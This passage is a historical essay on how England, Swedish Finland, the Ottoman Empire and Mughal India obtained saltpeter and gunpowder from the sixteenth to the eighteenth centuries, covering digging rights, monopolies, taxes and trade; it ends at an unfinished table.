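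The English also sought saltpeter in Morocco, whose rulers wanted cannonballs in return. Portugal objected to this trade, and successive popes had forbidden Christians to sell arms there. In 1577 Elizabeth promised Portugal that she would stop her merchants from exporting arms to Morocco. That same year the Moroccan ruler offered her saltpeter for shot, and she apparently accepted (Morris 2000, *The Role of the Government in the Import Substitution of Sailcloth, Cordage and Gunpowder*). A partnership led by the Earl of Leicester later imported Moroccan saltpeter at a loss for two years, then brought in 117,080 lb (about 53 tonnes) at a profit in its final year. The Moroccans may have stopped exports in 1590 because they needed the saltpeter themselves.

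The English Crown bought Gerard Honrick's instructions for nitre beds in 1561, but its saltpetermen did not adopt them. They dug out earth that animals had already enriched, which saved a year or more of waiting but meant going wherever the animals had been. Output was small at first. A memorandum of 1600 put English deliveries to the royal stores before 1588 at no more than 20 or 30 lasts (a last of powder was 2,400 lb). Its writer was praising the later system, so he may have understated the earlier deliveries, but the fleet that fought the Spanish Armada in 1588 did run short of powder.

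In January 1589 the Crown gave George Evelyn, his son John and their partner Richard Hill a patent, or royal grant, to dig saltpeter and make powder. They were to deliver 192,000 lb a year at 8d a pound. A new patent in 1599 raised the amount to 240,000 lb, cut the price to 7d and let the makers sell any surplus to merchants and other subjects at 10d. By 1602 they had so much left over that the ordnance officers, who ran the royal arsenal, recommended letting the Dutch buy 30 lasts. Morris treats these patents as a monopoly, but it was not complete, since Malden found that another powder maker was working near London in 1600.

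### What a saltpeterman could dig, cart and demand

A saltpeterman's commission obliged everyone to let him in. He could dig in dovecotes, barns, stables, outhouses and the empty parts of cellars and warehouses, but nowhere else in an inhabited house. Dovecotes had the richest earth, and the Evelyns called them "the chiefest nurses of saltpetre" in 1604. When he finished, he had to level the ground and pay to rebuild anything he had pulled down or undermined. He was then supposed to stay away for about four years while the nitrates formed again. Local magistrates settled disputes.

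A royal proclamation of 1625 limited saltpeter diggers to two hours a day in a dovecote, to avoid disturbing the birds. To keep the ground suitable for the King's powder makers, it also forbade owners of dovecotes and stables to pave or board the floors, or cover them with anything except good earth.

Saltpetermen could also require anyone with a suitable cart to carry saltpeter at a fixed rate, at first 4d a mile. Men from the district of Kingston upon Thames complained in the 1630s that the saltpetermen paid them for only seven of the eighteen miles to Croydon and deducted 18d from every load. The rate was then 6d a mile, so a carter received 2s for a load when he thought he had earned 9s. The towns are about ten miles apart by road, so the carters may have been counting the return journey.

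Each district had a weekly quota, which in 1630 ranged from 1 to 10 hundredweight, and saltpetermen who fell behind had a reason to dig in places they were supposed to leave alone. Nicholas Stephens, a saltpeterman in Oxfordshire, let his men dig up churches. At Knoyle in Wiltshire, saltpetermen dug twice in the stone pigeon house of the rector, Christopher Wren, father of the architect. After the first dig, in about 1629, Wren had to buttress a wall. After the second, in 1637, the north wall fell in, and the diggers refused to pay. Wren held an office in the Order of the Garter and could complain directly to the King. Few others could, and the Crown almost always sided with the saltpetermen.

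Some owners got rid of the earth instead. In 1634 a saltpeterman sent the Admiralty a list of people in Oxfordshire and Warwickshire who had carted the earth away from their pigeon houses, and warned that others would copy them.

### The Case of Saltpetre

In 1606 the King's judges met to advise him on his right to dig for saltpeter. Their opinion is known as the Case of Saltpetre, though it did not decide a lawsuit. *Case of Requisition*, a legal study of 1920, sets out their reasoning. The judges held that the King could take saltpeter because gunpowder defended the whole realm and so benefited every subject, but that he could not take a subject's trees, or his gravel to repair a royal house. They compared taking saltpeter to digging trenches on private land when an enemy is off the coast, or pulling down a house to stop a fire from spreading.

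The judges barred diggers from weakening walls or foundations, and from digging up the floor of a dwelling or of a barn that held corn or hay. Diggers could work in a stable or ox-house if they left room for the animals and repaired the floor promptly. They had to leave the property in as good a state as they had found it. The judges also classed the digging as purveyance, the Crown's old right to requisition supplies for its own use. Only the King's own ministers could exercise that right, and he could not grant it to anyone else.

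The rule against granting away the right to dig was hard to reconcile with royal practice. In May 1607 James I gave the Earl of Worcester, one of his courtiers, a patent to work all the saltpeter in England and Ireland for 21 years. Saltpetermen also paid for their posts. One claimed in 1628 that he paid the Duke of Buckingham, the royal favourite, £1,700 a year in rent for his commission. The Crown could reply that anyone who held its commission was its minister, but a man who had paid for the right to dig would want to recover the money.

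The opinion limited the damage a saltpeterman could do, but a householder still could not refuse him entry. Wren's pigeon house suggests that even the rule about walls was hard to enforce. The system rested on royal authority, since no act of Parliament mentioned the making of saltpeter before 1641. The Crown's lawyers were still citing the opinion after 1916 to argue that the government could occupy a building in wartime without paying. *Case of Requisition* answers that the judges' example of the trenches described what any subject may do in an emergency, not a special power of the Crown.

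### Powder due and powder delivered

The averages below, calculated from Morris's yearly figures for contracts and deliveries, indicate how well the system supplied the King.

| Years | Due each year | Delivered each year, on average | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1602 | 240,000 lb | 240,000 lb (100%) | War with Spain; the Crown paid in full |
| 1611–1614 | 96,000 lb | 96,000 lb (100%) | Peace and a small contract |
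| 1625–1628 | 576,000 lb | 204,000 lb (35%) | War with Spain, then also France; unpaid bills |
| 1629–1634 | 576,000 lb | 72,000 lb (12.5%) | War ending, then peace; unpaid bills |
| 1635–1639 | 576,000 lb | 528,000 lb (92%) | The Crown sold all the powder itself |

The contract of 1624 called for 20 lasts a month, or about 260 tonnes a year, which was 1.8 times what the Evelyns had delivered in their best year under Elizabeth. The supply then failed, mainly because the Crown did not pay in full. For powder delivered between 1621 and 1625, it owed John Evelyn £21,126 and paid £12,100. He refused to deliver more in 1625 because he could not afford it. The saltpetermen in turn went unpaid, and for a time in 1627 refused to renew their commissions. In 1628 the Crown bought Dutch powder instead, which an ordnance officer said was worse than Evelyn's and cost twice as much.

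When officials accused the Evelyns of breaking their contract, they replied that the saltpetermen had failed to deliver 700 lasts of saltpeter. A commission found that the Evelyns had supplied powder in proportion to the saltpeter they received. But they also said they had sold 609 lasts of powder to other buyers, as the contract allowed if the Crown did not pay. That was two and a half years of the Crown's full order. Morris doubts that private buyers received much of the King's supply, because they complained of shortages too. Even so, private buyers with cash could evidently buy from the royal contractor at times when the King could not.

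The figures for 1629 to 1634 probably exaggerate the shortage, because the King needed less powder as his wars ended. In October 1629 the royal stores were full enough that his council let the East India Company, which had a monopoly on English trade with Asia, export fifty tons of saltpeter and a thousand barrels of powder.

Once the Crown began to take the full contract again, the supply of saltpeter limited gunpowder production. In early 1639 officials reckoned that all the saltpeter made in England fell more than 40 lasts short of the year's needs, and by November 1641 the shortfall had reached 89 lasts. Merchants supplied 28 percent of the saltpeter that reached the royal storehouse between May and November 1637. Imports could also be much cheaper. In 1636 merchants offered North African saltpeter at 45s a hundredweight, while English saltpeter cost 75s to make.

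### The peasant levy in Finland

In the late sixteenth century, the Swedish crown tried to avoid importing saltpeter by building its own works in Finland, which it ruled, and making the peasants there deliver the raw materials. Lappalainen (2021) finds in *Manufacturing Saltpetre in Finland in the Late 16th and Early 17th Centuries* that this "saltpetre tax" caused so much conflict that the system did not work as the crown had hoped.

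In 1624 the saltpeter works at Moisio required more than 3,500 barrels of earth and sheep manure and about 365 barrels of ash from two districts, as well as firewood and straw. Even noble estates, which normally paid no taxes, had to contribute earth. Finnish farmers were already short of manure because their meadows fed too few cattle, and giving it up made their crops more likely to fail. Peasants who obeyed the levy could therefore lose part of the next harvest, a more serious loss than the floor an English householder might lose to a saltpeterman. Many delivered late or not at all, and around Viipuri, near the Russian border, some were too poor to deliver anything.

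The crown paid saltpeter makers by output, and only on delivery. In 1605 the maker at Rantasalmi took about 700 kg to the arsenal at Viipuri and received 89¼ barrels of grain for himself and his workmen. Lappalainen considers this an almost brilliant way to control distant works, since a maker had every reason to keep his buildings and pans in repair. But he also went unpaid if the peasants held back their manure, and he had no authority over them, so he depended on the bailiff, the crown's local tax official. A maker at Ulvila who was on bad terms with his bailiff took grain, butter and a sheep from the peasants himself, and a court ordered him to pay them back.

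These efforts produced modest amounts of saltpeter. If the 700 kg from Rantasalmi was a full year's output, one nuniya family in Bihar could have produced about as much crude saltpeter in a season. In 1629 the crown leased out the Finnish works. Leaseholders pressed the peasants harder, and some collected the tax in money, bought saltpeter abroad and let the works decay. From 1644 peasants could lawfully pay in money, according to the Swedish Finn Historical Society's *Early Industries in Finland*. Lappalainen warns against overstating the failings, because the works supplied saltpeter for decades while demand kept growing. It is still unclear how much the Swedish army relied on imports.

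### The Crown as the only seller, 1635 to 1641

By 1635 Charles I was ruling England without Parliament and needed money. That year he took over the wholesale trade in gunpowder. The contractors had to deliver everything they made to the royal stores, and anyone else had to buy powder from the King or from a retailer he supplied. In 1637 he banned imports and raised the price to 18d a pound. He was paying the makers 7½d, which left a profit of 140 percent.

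Historians have usually explained the Crown's interest in gunpowder by national security, but Morris argues that money mattered at least as much. The Crown kept buying foreign powder when it was cheap, held down the price it paid English makers, and finally used its monopoly to raise revenue. She also doubts that Charles took over the trade to keep powder from his opponents, because retailers could resell it to anyone in the country.

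The high price did keep powder from some people who needed it, and the complaints came mainly from merchants and shipowners. Parliament had spared gunpowder when it outlawed most monopolies in 1624. The next year Sir John Coke, a secretary of state, defended the exception. He argued that people would let only the King's men dig in their houses, and that open competition would raise the price of saltpeter and exhaust the earth. By 1641 Parliament no longer accepted this, and it passed an act that allowed anyone to import powder and saltpeter or make powder in England. In the act, Parliament blamed the monopoly for high prices, ruined powder works, and the loss of ships and sailors to pirates. In the Grand Remonstrance, its list of grievances from the same year, it also complained of the "vexation and oppression" caused by the saltpetermen.

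### Subjects who had to own weapons

English governments expected many of their subjects to be armed. An act of 1558 required people to keep weapons and armour according to their wealth, and the richest had to provide twenty harquebuses each. Parliament repealed the act in 1604, but the counties kept their trained bands, companies of part-time soldiers who drilled with pikes and muskets.

The Crown planned for the powder that its militia, the trained bands, would need. An official estimate of 1637 allowed 31 lasts a year for the King's ships and for Ireland, 50 for merchants, and 73 for the trained bands. An estimate of 1638 allowed 47 lasts for the navy and the forts and 94 for the trained bands. The Crown expected the militia to use about twice as much powder as its own forces. The militia had to pay for its powder, so the monopoly made money from armed subjects rather than disarming them.

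When the Crown did want to keep weapons from people, it passed laws restricting ownership. A statute of Henry VIII had barred people with less than £100 a year from keeping handguns, with some exceptions, notably for townsmen. In November 1605 officials found 36 barrels of gunpowder that Catholic conspirators had hidden under the House of Lords to blow up the King and Parliament. If the barrels held the usual 100 lb each, they contained less than a sixth of what the royal contractors had promised to deliver every month, and would have cost about £150 at the lawful retail price. The contractors had delivered nothing to the Crown that year or the year before. Nobody knows for certain where the plotters got their powder. In response, Parliament passed an act in 1606 ordering magistrates to take weapons and gunpowder from convicted Catholics, but the act did not address the manufacture of powder.

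In Ireland, by contrast, the Crown had tried to keep saltpeter making secret from subjects it feared. Lord Carew, the master general of the ordnance, admitted in 1625 that earlier governments had been "careful to keep the manufacture thereof from the knowledge of the Irish". He suggested making saltpeter there anyway, because the King was short of it.

### Powder in the Civil War

When war between Charles I and Parliament began in 1642, Parliament held the large powder mills and the Tower of London, where the Crown kept its stores. The King moved his court to Oxford, which had no ready supply of powder and no one who could make it.

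The King turned to men whose trade his monopoly had outlawed. The Baber family had been making powder illegally in Bristol since at least 1603, according to The Power of Petitioning's *1668, William Baber, a gunpowder maker, requests payment for providing powder*. In 1631 officials reported that William Baber and another maker had bartered with a saltpeterman for the King's saltpeter and taken it to Bristol secretly at night. Baber now moved to Oxford as the King's leading powder maker, and in the first half of 1643 he delivered nearly 150 barrels.

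At 100 lb a barrel, that was about 15,000 lb, or one-twentieth of what the royal contractor had delivered in an average half-year in 1639. With the 10 g musket charge used earlier, it would give 10,000 musketeers 68 shots each. With a siege-gun charge of 3.6 kg, it would give about 1,900 rounds, which would last ten guns less than ten days if each fired twenty rounds a day. Illegal makers had continued to practise their craft through four decades of prohibition, but they could not quickly replace the large mills around London.

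Baber went back to Bristol in spring 1644, and the King's ordnance commissioners took over the Oxford works, which made only a fraction of what his armies needed. In a petition of 1668, Baber claimed to have supplied large quantities at Bristol, Worcester, Shrewsbury, Taunton and Exeter as well. He was asking for money he said the Crown still owed him, so he had reason to overstate the amounts.

Parliament also ran short of saltpeter and returned to the practice it had condemned in the Grand Remonstrance. By October 1643 it had empowered its agents to search and dig in pigeon houses, stables, yards and outhouses between sunrise and sunset. It could also import freely through London. The Royalists relied on imports too, and according to Reviews in History, only these kept their war effort going.

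The difference in supply affected at least one campaign. In September 1643, after a day's fighting at Newbury, the King's army was too short of powder to continue and withdrew, which let Parliament's main army march home to London. Reviews in History concludes that the shortage probably contributed to the King's defeat. That seems right, but it is hard to say how much it contributed, because Parliament also had London's money, the navy and, from 1644, a Scottish army. The King lost the arsenal, the mills and the capital at the outset. The powder shortage restricted his campaigns and sieges, but he still raised armies that fought for almost four years.

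After the monarchy returned in 1660, the government had good reason to fear former rebels, many of whom knew how to use a musket. The Militia Act of 1662 let county officials search the houses of anyone they judged dangerous and seize any weapons, but the government did not try to restore the powder monopoly.

### Saltpeter from India

Indian saltpeter finally removed the need for digging. The East India Company had begun to bring small quantities to England under James I. In 1635 Charles I agreed to pay the Company £3 3s 4d a hundredweight, the same price his powder maker paid for English saltpeter, and by 1637 the price was £3 10s. Indian saltpeter therefore did not yet save the Crown money, but the supply could grow without more digging in England.

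Under Charles II (1660–1685), the East India Company's saltpeter imports passed 1,000 tons in some years. In the 1630s his father, Charles I, had struggled to reach a target of 288 tons from English soil. The government could now fill its magazines from one company's warehouses instead of sending saltpetermen to thousands of farmyards, and householders could pave their stables. But the government's gunpowder supply depended on how much the company could buy in India and carry safely home.

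## The Ottoman Empire: state powder works and armed subjects, 1450s to 1821

The Ottoman Empire could dig the saltpeter it needed at home, whereas England came to rely on saltpeter from India. The sultans captured Istanbul in 1453 and ruled from there, and by the late sixteenth century their lands stretched from Hungary to Iraq and Egypt. They ran cannon foundries and powder works, put villages that produced saltpeter under their treasury, and restricted private sales of saltpeter.

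The historian William McNeill argued that empires like the Ottoman Empire arose because rulers who could monopolise the new artillery could overcome local rivals and join their lands into large, centralised states. His colleague Marshall Hodgson called such states "gunpowder empires", and McNeill also applied the idea to Russia and Mughal India. He contrasted these empires with western Europe, where the best gun founders worked in the Low Countries. France and the Habsburgs divided that region between them, so neither could monopolise artillery or absorb the other.

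The Ottomans won the core of their lands in Anatolia and the Balkans before they had many guns, and they already ruled much of both regions when their cannon battered the walls of Istanbul in 1453. Chiang's *Muskets Made the Ottoman State?* draws on the work of the historian Gábor Ágoston to argue that numbers, planning and supply mattered as much as firearms. In 1456 a sultan with 50,000 men and first-rate artillery failed to take Belgrade from about 28,000 defenders, most of them badly equipped peasants. Most janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, did not carry firearms until the second half of the sixteenth century, after the great conquests.

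McNeill's thesis fits the ownership of heavy guns inside the empire better. The seventeenth-century traveller Evliya Çelebi was proud that only the sultan had very large cannon, as Faroqhi (2018) reports in *Making Things to Serve Sultans, Viziers and Army Commanders (1450-1800)*. The government cast cannon at its foundry in Istanbul, in the quarter still called Tophane. Few subjects could have competed with it. In the sixteenth century, the price of casting one gun, probably a large one, would have fed 800 soldiers for a month, according to Ágoston (1992) in *A török hadsereg lőporellátása a 16—17. századi magyarországi hadjáratokban*, a study of the Ottoman army's powder supply. Muskets and their powder were much harder for the sultan to monopolize.

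### Powder works from Buda to Baghdad

The Ottomans called a powder works a baruthane, and Istanbul had several. At Kâğıthane, on a stream outside the city, waterwheels powered 100 bronze mortars, and Evliya counted 200 workers. After a rebuilding in 1570 this works made about 17 tonnes of powder a month, and an older one near the Hippodrome made about half as much, according to İstanbul Tarihi's *The Gunpowder Factories of Istanbul*. Faroqhi, however, dates the centralised baruthane to the eighteenth century and describes smaller workshops before then, coordinated by the central armoury. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as central, since the capital had large works early on but the army also got powder from many other places.

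In 1698 an explosion at the Şehremini powder works, inside the city, killed seven workers and twenty horses and destroyed 425 houses. The government moved production to Bakırköy, beyond the walls, where a new baruthane opened in 1701.

The provinces made a large share of the powder. The table combines Ágoston's figures for the provincial works with İstanbul Tarihi's for the capital.

| Works | Period | Output a year |
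|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Later sixteenth century | 216 tonnes |
| Baghdad, 16 workshops | 1575–1576 | About 270 tonnes |
| Buda, in Hungary | Later sixteenth century | About 54–162 tonnes |
| Bor, in central Anatolia | Mid-seventeenth century | About 108 tonnes |
| Kâğıthane and Şehremini, Istanbul | Late seventeenth century | About 169 tonnes |
| Bakırköy, Istanbul | Eighteenth century | About 85–169 tonnes |

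Egypt alone made about twice as much as the Evelyns delivered to Elizabeth I in their best year. Ágoston warned in 1992 that historians could not yet add up the output of all the empire's works at any one date, so the rows cannot be added up to give a total for the empire. Frey estimates a lower Ottoman output than Ágoston's figures suggest, but the two historians describe different periods.

Some of the Buda figures also reflect orders more than deliveries. In 1570 the governor there reported that he had sent about 54 tonnes of powder to Belgrade and could send another 108. Istanbul told him to send 162 instead. Nobody knows whether he did, and the following year he blamed rain for failing to fill another order of the same size. These details come from Ágoston's study of the Buda works, *XVI. Yüzyılda Macaristan'da Osmanlı Barut Üretimi*.

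The powder workers had some bargaining power. In 1567 part of the Buda works caught fire two hours after starting up, because the pestles were striking the bottoms of oversized mortars. The workers fled and refused to return unless they were paid more, and monthly instead of quarterly. Orders from around that time put their pay at 10 akçe (small silver coins) a day, while a janissary earned 5 to 7.

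### Saltpeter as a tax, a budget item and a forced sale

Saltpeter was found in many parts of the empire, and provincial governors had to report new deposits to Istanbul. If a deposit lay in a village whose taxes supported a cavalryman, the treasury tried to take over the village and gave him other revenues in exchange. Ágoston describes three ways of extracting the saltpeter.

Some villages and towns delivered a fixed amount of saltpeter in exchange for exemption from certain taxes, usually the extraordinary levies raised for war. In 1688–89 officials listed 790 households around Kyustendil, now in Bulgaria, that each owed 24.6 kg to the powder works at Salonica. That is less than a tenth of what a nuniya family in Bihar could produce in a poor season, so these households probably farmed and made saltpeter as a side duty. The Hungarian town of Nagykőrös sent Buda between 1.5 and 3.4 tonnes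 a year and deducted its value from the town's taxes.

In the main saltpeter districts, the government set aside particular local taxes to pay for production. The district of Karaman, which supplied the works at Bor, made 178 tonnes of saltpeter in 1637–38 under this system. This cost about 1.9 million akçe, including transport and repairs to the works. In most years of the 1630s and 1640s, Karaman produced about 119 tonnes.

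When a campaign needed more saltpeter, officials made compulsory purchases at a price they set. The treasury at Buda paid 200 akçe for a kantar of 54 kg in 1558–59, or about 4.5 akçe an okka (1.23 kg). Around 1570, Hungarian merchants were asking 12.5 akçe an okka. Prices may have risen in between, but such a wide gap suggests the state was paying well below the market rate. In 1664 the state paid 25 akçe an okka, which by then was worth only 9.4 of the older coins.

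Even at official prices, buying saltpeter for a long war was expensive. In 1668–69, near the end of a war with Venice over Crete, the government bought 416 tonnes for about 10.2 million akçe, nearly a month's pay for the whole janissary corps of almost 54,000 men.

Producers had good reason to sell privately, since merchants could pay nearly three times as much as the treasury. In September 1568 the government learned that merchants and others in the Belgrade district were buying saltpeter. It ordered local officials to reserve all saltpeter for the treasury and confiscate any they found in private hands. Such bans existed on both sides of the Hungarian frontier and grew stricter in wartime. Ágoston interprets them as measures to secure supply. The Ottomans were also concerned about what their enemies could buy further away, and were rumoured to have asked for a halt to exports from India.

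The Habsburg side of Hungary also banned selling saltpeter to the enemy. In 1596 the Hungarian Diet, an assembly of nobles and towns, required landowners to sell the emperor as much saltpeter as he needed at a fair price. They could sell the rest only inside the country, and anyone caught smuggling it out would be beheaded. The Diet explained that it wanted lords, towns, soldiers and even serfs to have powder for their guns.

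Neither ban stopped the trade. In 1570, Hungarian merchants around Gyula and Csanád offered to sell the Ottomans at least 400 to 500 kantar (over 20 tonnes) of saltpeter a year. Ágoston cites them as an example of producers and traders who were always willing to supply the enemy for a good profit.

### Self-sufficient until the 1760s

For about two centuries this mixture of taxes, purchases and local works gave the sultan enough powder. Ágoston's *Firearms and Military Adaptation* (2014) finds that the Ottomans were self-sufficient in weapons and munitions. Salim Ayduz, reviewing Ágoston's book *Guns for the Sultan* (2005), reports that powder production met the empire's needs until the mid-eighteenth century.

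The claim of self-sufficiency applies to the empire as a whole. No single works could supply the armies fighting in its own region, so the government had to move powder long distances. During the war of 1593–1606 against the Habsburgs, commanders in Hungary repeatedly begged for more. In 1593 the government ordered 378 tonnes from Egypt, well over a year's output there. The empire was also not fully self-sufficient in sulfur. Before 1570, Hungary imported it from Poland and Habsburg territory, and Egypt and Syria later received some from Venice and Trieste.

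The system failed in the war with Russia that began in 1768. Mahmud Raif, an Ottoman official who wrote in the 1790s, claimed that the three main works were producing powder like mud, fit only for festivals. The army had to buy powder abroad, some of it good but much of it bad. Faroqhi confirms that the empire imported powder from as far away as Sweden. Mahmud Raif was promoting his sultan's reforms and had reason to exaggerate the old works' faults, but they do seem to have been badly managed. Bakırköy listed 366 workers on its payroll but never employed that many, and the men who ran the works held one-year posts and used them to enrich themselves.

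In 1793 Sultan Selim III put all the powder works under one ministry, and in 1796 he opened a new water-powered works at Azadlu, outside Istanbul. Mahmud Raif boasted that the empire could now sell powder to other countries. İstanbul Tarihi gives a figure of 564 tonnes a year for the new works but adds that it never made the desired amount and never exported any. Ayduz nevertheless credits the reforms with making the empire self-sufficient in powder again.

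### The contractors of Niğde

Askin (2025), in *Saltpeter Contracts and Rival Contractors in the 18th-Century Niğde, 1696–1774*, studies Niğde, a city close to Bor, and challenges the way historians have usually described Ottoman saltpeter, as a state business that left little room for private profit. In their account, the imperial works in Istanbul sent officials with money to buy saltpeter on the spot, and a ban on imports kept out competition.

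Askin finds that the imperial works provided less than 20 percent of the money for buying saltpeter there in the eighteenth century. Wealthy contractors, some of whom lived elsewhere, supplied the rest. Peasants scraped up nitrate-rich soil and sold it to a contractor for very little. His men stored it in their cellars and delivered it to a local mill for refining. The mill owner signed a contract that recorded the soil and any cash advance as a debt, and agreed to sell the saltpeter to the contractor at a price fixed beforehand.

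The profits were attractive, and as the Ottomans' long wars raised demand, rivals competed fiercely for contracts and tried to exhaust each other's resources. In Niğde, saltpeter production was a private industry, and the state was its main customer. Evidence from one district cannot be generalized to the whole empire, but Niğde lay in one of the main saltpeter regions.

This arrangement supplied the army but was a weak way to keep powder from subjects, because private men handled the saltpeter at every stage from soil to refined crystals, and a contractor's cellar was presumably harder to inspect than a state warehouse. Private powder mills also operated in Istanbul, making explosives for fireworks and other uses. Faroqhi notes that officials often made trouble for these mills but did not eliminate them.

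### Muskets for hire

Chiang, following Ágoston's book, writes that the Ottomans declared the firearms and munitions industries state monopolies. The monopoly seems to have meant little in practice for handguns. Faroqhi finds that private gunsmiths typically made them and mostly escaped official control, for reasons that remain unclear. Their small workshops did well, and buyers often thought their guns better than others. Makers signed their guns partly as advertising. Europeans were eager to get Ottoman barrels, which smiths made from coiled sheets of metal to reduce the risk of bursting.

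Officials probably tolerated these gunsmiths in part because the army depended on them. From the late sixteenth century it hired large numbers of sekban, peasant musketeers who served for a single campaign. They were cheap and quick to raise, and the government did not issue them weapons, so they must have bought their own. Closing the private workshops would have disarmed part of the army.

When a campaign ended, discharged sekban stayed together under their captains and looked for work with a provincial governor, according to Halil İnalcık, a leading historian of the empire whom Chiang quotes. If they found none, they roamed the countryside and took money and food from undefended villages. The government then hunted them as Celalis, its name for the rebels and bandits who overran much of Anatolia around 1600. The disorder returned with every war because the sultan needed musketeers and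 hired more of them.

The government urged governors to enlist as many sekban as they could to fight the Celalis, and the governors overtaxed the peasants to pay for these private armies. When the government dismissed them for this, some took their men over to the Celalis. Chiang also points to bad harvests in a colder climate, inflation and heavy taxes as causes of the revolts, since they made soldiering or robbery pay better than farming. The sekban system gave muskets to men whom these hardships had already driven off the land.

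Barkey (2018), in *Bandits and Bureaucrats*, argues that these former mercenaries wanted a share of the state's resources rather than its overthrow, and that the government could manage them by making deals. If she is right, a paid post could quiet a Celali leader for a while, though it left his men armed.

Around 1600 the government tried to control gun ownership by repeatedly forbidding the sale of muskets to ordinary subjects and sending out well-publicised missions to collect the guns already in circulation. Faroqhi thinks these measures probably achieved little, since muskets were easy to hide and the army still wanted recruits who brought their own. Men in many regions came to see owning a firearm as part of manhood.

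How the Celalis got their powder is less clear than how they got their guns. Some probably kept it from their last campaign or took it from the forces sent against them. They did not need much. The saltpeter that one Kyustendil household owed the state would have made enough powder for more than 3,000 musket shots.

The government's own troops were also a danger. In 1622 janissaries revolted against Sultan Osman II, who had tried to reform them, and killed him. His control of the powder works and the cannon foundry did not protect him from soldiers whom the state supplied.

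### Dimitsana

Dimitsana is a mountain town in the Peloponnese, the peninsula in southern Greece that the Ottomans called the Morea. A tax register from the reign of Süleyman I (1520–1566) lists powder mills connected with the town and names residents who supplied powder to fortresses in the region, including Patras and Nafplio. In return, they were exempt from the ispençe, a tax on Christian subjects, and from extraordinary levies, according to Dimitsana.gr's *First archival evidence of gunpowder production in Dimitsana*.

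This let the government supply distant garrisons without spending cash or hauling powder from Istanbul. The makers were Greek Christians working in their own town, and the exemption gave their families a reason to keep up the craft.

In 1821 the Greeks rose against the sultan, and the mills of Dimitsana made powder for the rebels. The register, which is more than 250 years older than the revolt, shows that the state had once encouraged powder making there, but it cannot show that the same families or mills had worked without a break. The Greek rebels already had powder makers among their own people, whereas the Jurchen had to capture Song artisans to learn how to make gunpowder bombs.

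## Mughal India: licences, first purchase and the European companies, to 1757

Unlike the Ottomans, who took saltpeter from many villages as a tax, rulers in northern India dealt mostly with merchants. They leased out the trade, sold licences to buyers, and claimed what their own armies needed before anyone else could buy. The Mughal emperors did this for most of the seventeenth century, and the governors of Bengal and Bihar continued the practice as the empire weakened.

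### From state monopoly to open bazaar

By the 1460s the sultans of Jaunpur and Bengal, two neighbouring states on the Ganges plain, had made saltpeter a state monopoly and put their chief merchants in charge of it. *The Indian saltpeter trade, the military revolution and the rise of Britain* cites two Persian dictionaries written by court scholars, which are good evidence that the arrangement existed but don't show whether villagers obeyed it.

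The monopoly does not seem to have survived the wars of the next century. Sher Shah, an Afghan ruler who drove out the second Mughal emperor in 1540, recruited peasants with matchlocks from this region, and his officials had orders to buy in the public bazaar at current prices. Hemu, a general who fought the Mughals in 1556, had started out selling saltpeter in back lanes, according to the hostile chronicler Abu al-Fazl.

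Abu al-Fazl's long account of government under the emperor Akbar (r. 1556–1605) leads Frey to conclude that the state held only a fraction of the empire's firearms. Soldiers and their commanders probably had powder made locally when they needed it, and the state occasionally bought some in the bazaars. Part of this argument rests on what Abu al-Fazl leaves out, since he does not mention the saltpeter grounds of Bihar. Nobody knows exactly how Akbar's army got its powder, but a strict monopoly would probably have left some trace in so thorough a survey.

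One early attempt to keep firearms from an enemy targeted gunners. Rumi Khan, a Turkish artillery expert who served Akbar's father, cut off the hands of the enemy gunners he captured, apparently to protect his own value as a specialist. After he did this to 300 men at the fortress of Chunar, the emperor ordered him to stop.

### The emperor's first call

Sometime between the 1580s and the 1620s, the Mughals took control of the saltpeter trade around Agra, their capital. The emperor had the right of first purchase at the start of each production season. Once he had taken what he wanted, other buyers could compete for the rest, but they needed a licence.

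Before a campaign in Afghanistan in 1629, the emperor Shah Jahan ordered about 234 tonnes of saltpeter. If this was refined, it would have made about 312 tonnes of gunpowder, more than the English Crown then ordered in a year. The order took most of the supply at Agra and left the English East India Company and its Dutch rival, the VOC, competing for the rest. Frey bases this account on letters from English merchants in India, who had reason to complain about prices but also followed the market closely.

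Licences became very expensive once the emperor's chief merchants understood how badly the foreigners wanted saltpeter. The VOC made a profit of nearly 1,000 percent on it in the early 1650s, so it could afford high fees. A licence could also be a reward for military help. After Dutch engineers helped the Mughals besiege the Portuguese at Hughli, in the Ganges delta, in 1632, the VOC received low customs duties and permission to buy saltpeter in Bengal.

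The system gave the emperor his supply, but it could not confine foreign buyers to one place. When saltpeter ran short at Agra, they went to Ahmadabad in the west. They also bought on the southeast coast, until war and famine there drove them to Bengal. In the western Deccan, Shivaji, a Maratha ruler who fought the Mughals, monopolized saltpeter buying. No Indian ruler controlled all these sources. In 1668 the English abandoned Agra and Ahmadabad as sources, and soon they were buying nearly all their saltpeter at Patna, the capital of Bihar.

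### From the nuniya to the ship

The supply of saltpeter to Patna depended on a chain of loans. The village nuniyas were very poor, but they had to fund many months of work before they had anything to sell. An agent called an asamiya advanced them cash under a yearly contract, and they repaid him in saltpeter. Contractors at Niğde in Anatolia used much the same method with their mill owners.

The asamiya passed the saltpeter on to one of the dadani merchants, the Patna brokers who financed the trade. Because a rival company might bribe him to sell elsewhere, he had to post a bond of up to 1,000 rupees (about £100, or five years' wages for a Dutch sailmaker). A dadani merchant rarely worked for more than one European company, so each company had its own supply line from the villages.

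Each year the nawab, or governor, leased the saltpeter trade of Bihar, usually to the provincial government's chief merchant, who ranked above the brokers. In theory the whole output went to Patna, where the leaseholder sold it to a small group of licensed buyers. Until 1750 the brokers were his subcontractors, and he could discipline them by threatening their licences. From the 1680s the brokers usually stood together against the Europeans, who tried to play them off against one another to bring down the price.

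The rules were much weaker in the villages. Only a few nuniyas were licensed to make saltpeter, and most could legally make only table salt. But the two processes were almost the same, so a family licensed to make salt already had the skill, pots and furnace to make saltpeter, and an official would have had to look into the pots to tell which it was making.

The nawab could also use the yearly grants to assert his authority over merchants. In 1715 the English closed their Patna office and left local subcontractors to buy for them. When the English returned in 1718, their former agent Janarddan Seth and a group of Muslim and Armenian merchants had taken over their share with the nawab's permission, which he then withdrew.

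### Where the saltpeter went

In 1688 the Dutch East India Company's (VOC's) resident merchants at Patna estimated that Bihar produced about 6,143 tonnes of crude saltpeter a year. The VOC bought 1,046 tonnes and the English company 815. On these figures from Frey, the two companies took 30 percent of the output, which suggests that most of it stayed in Asia.

Jha (2013) gives a rather different account of the same Dutch report in *The political economy of the Ganga River*. He puts the refined output at 127,238 *man* (an Indian unit of weight) and reports that only about 17 percent of it was used in India. The table combines the two accounts, on the assumption that the companies bought refined saltpeter. It converts the *man* at 27.18 kg, the rate Frey appears to have used.

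| Destination | Tonnes a year | Share of refined output |
|---|---|---|
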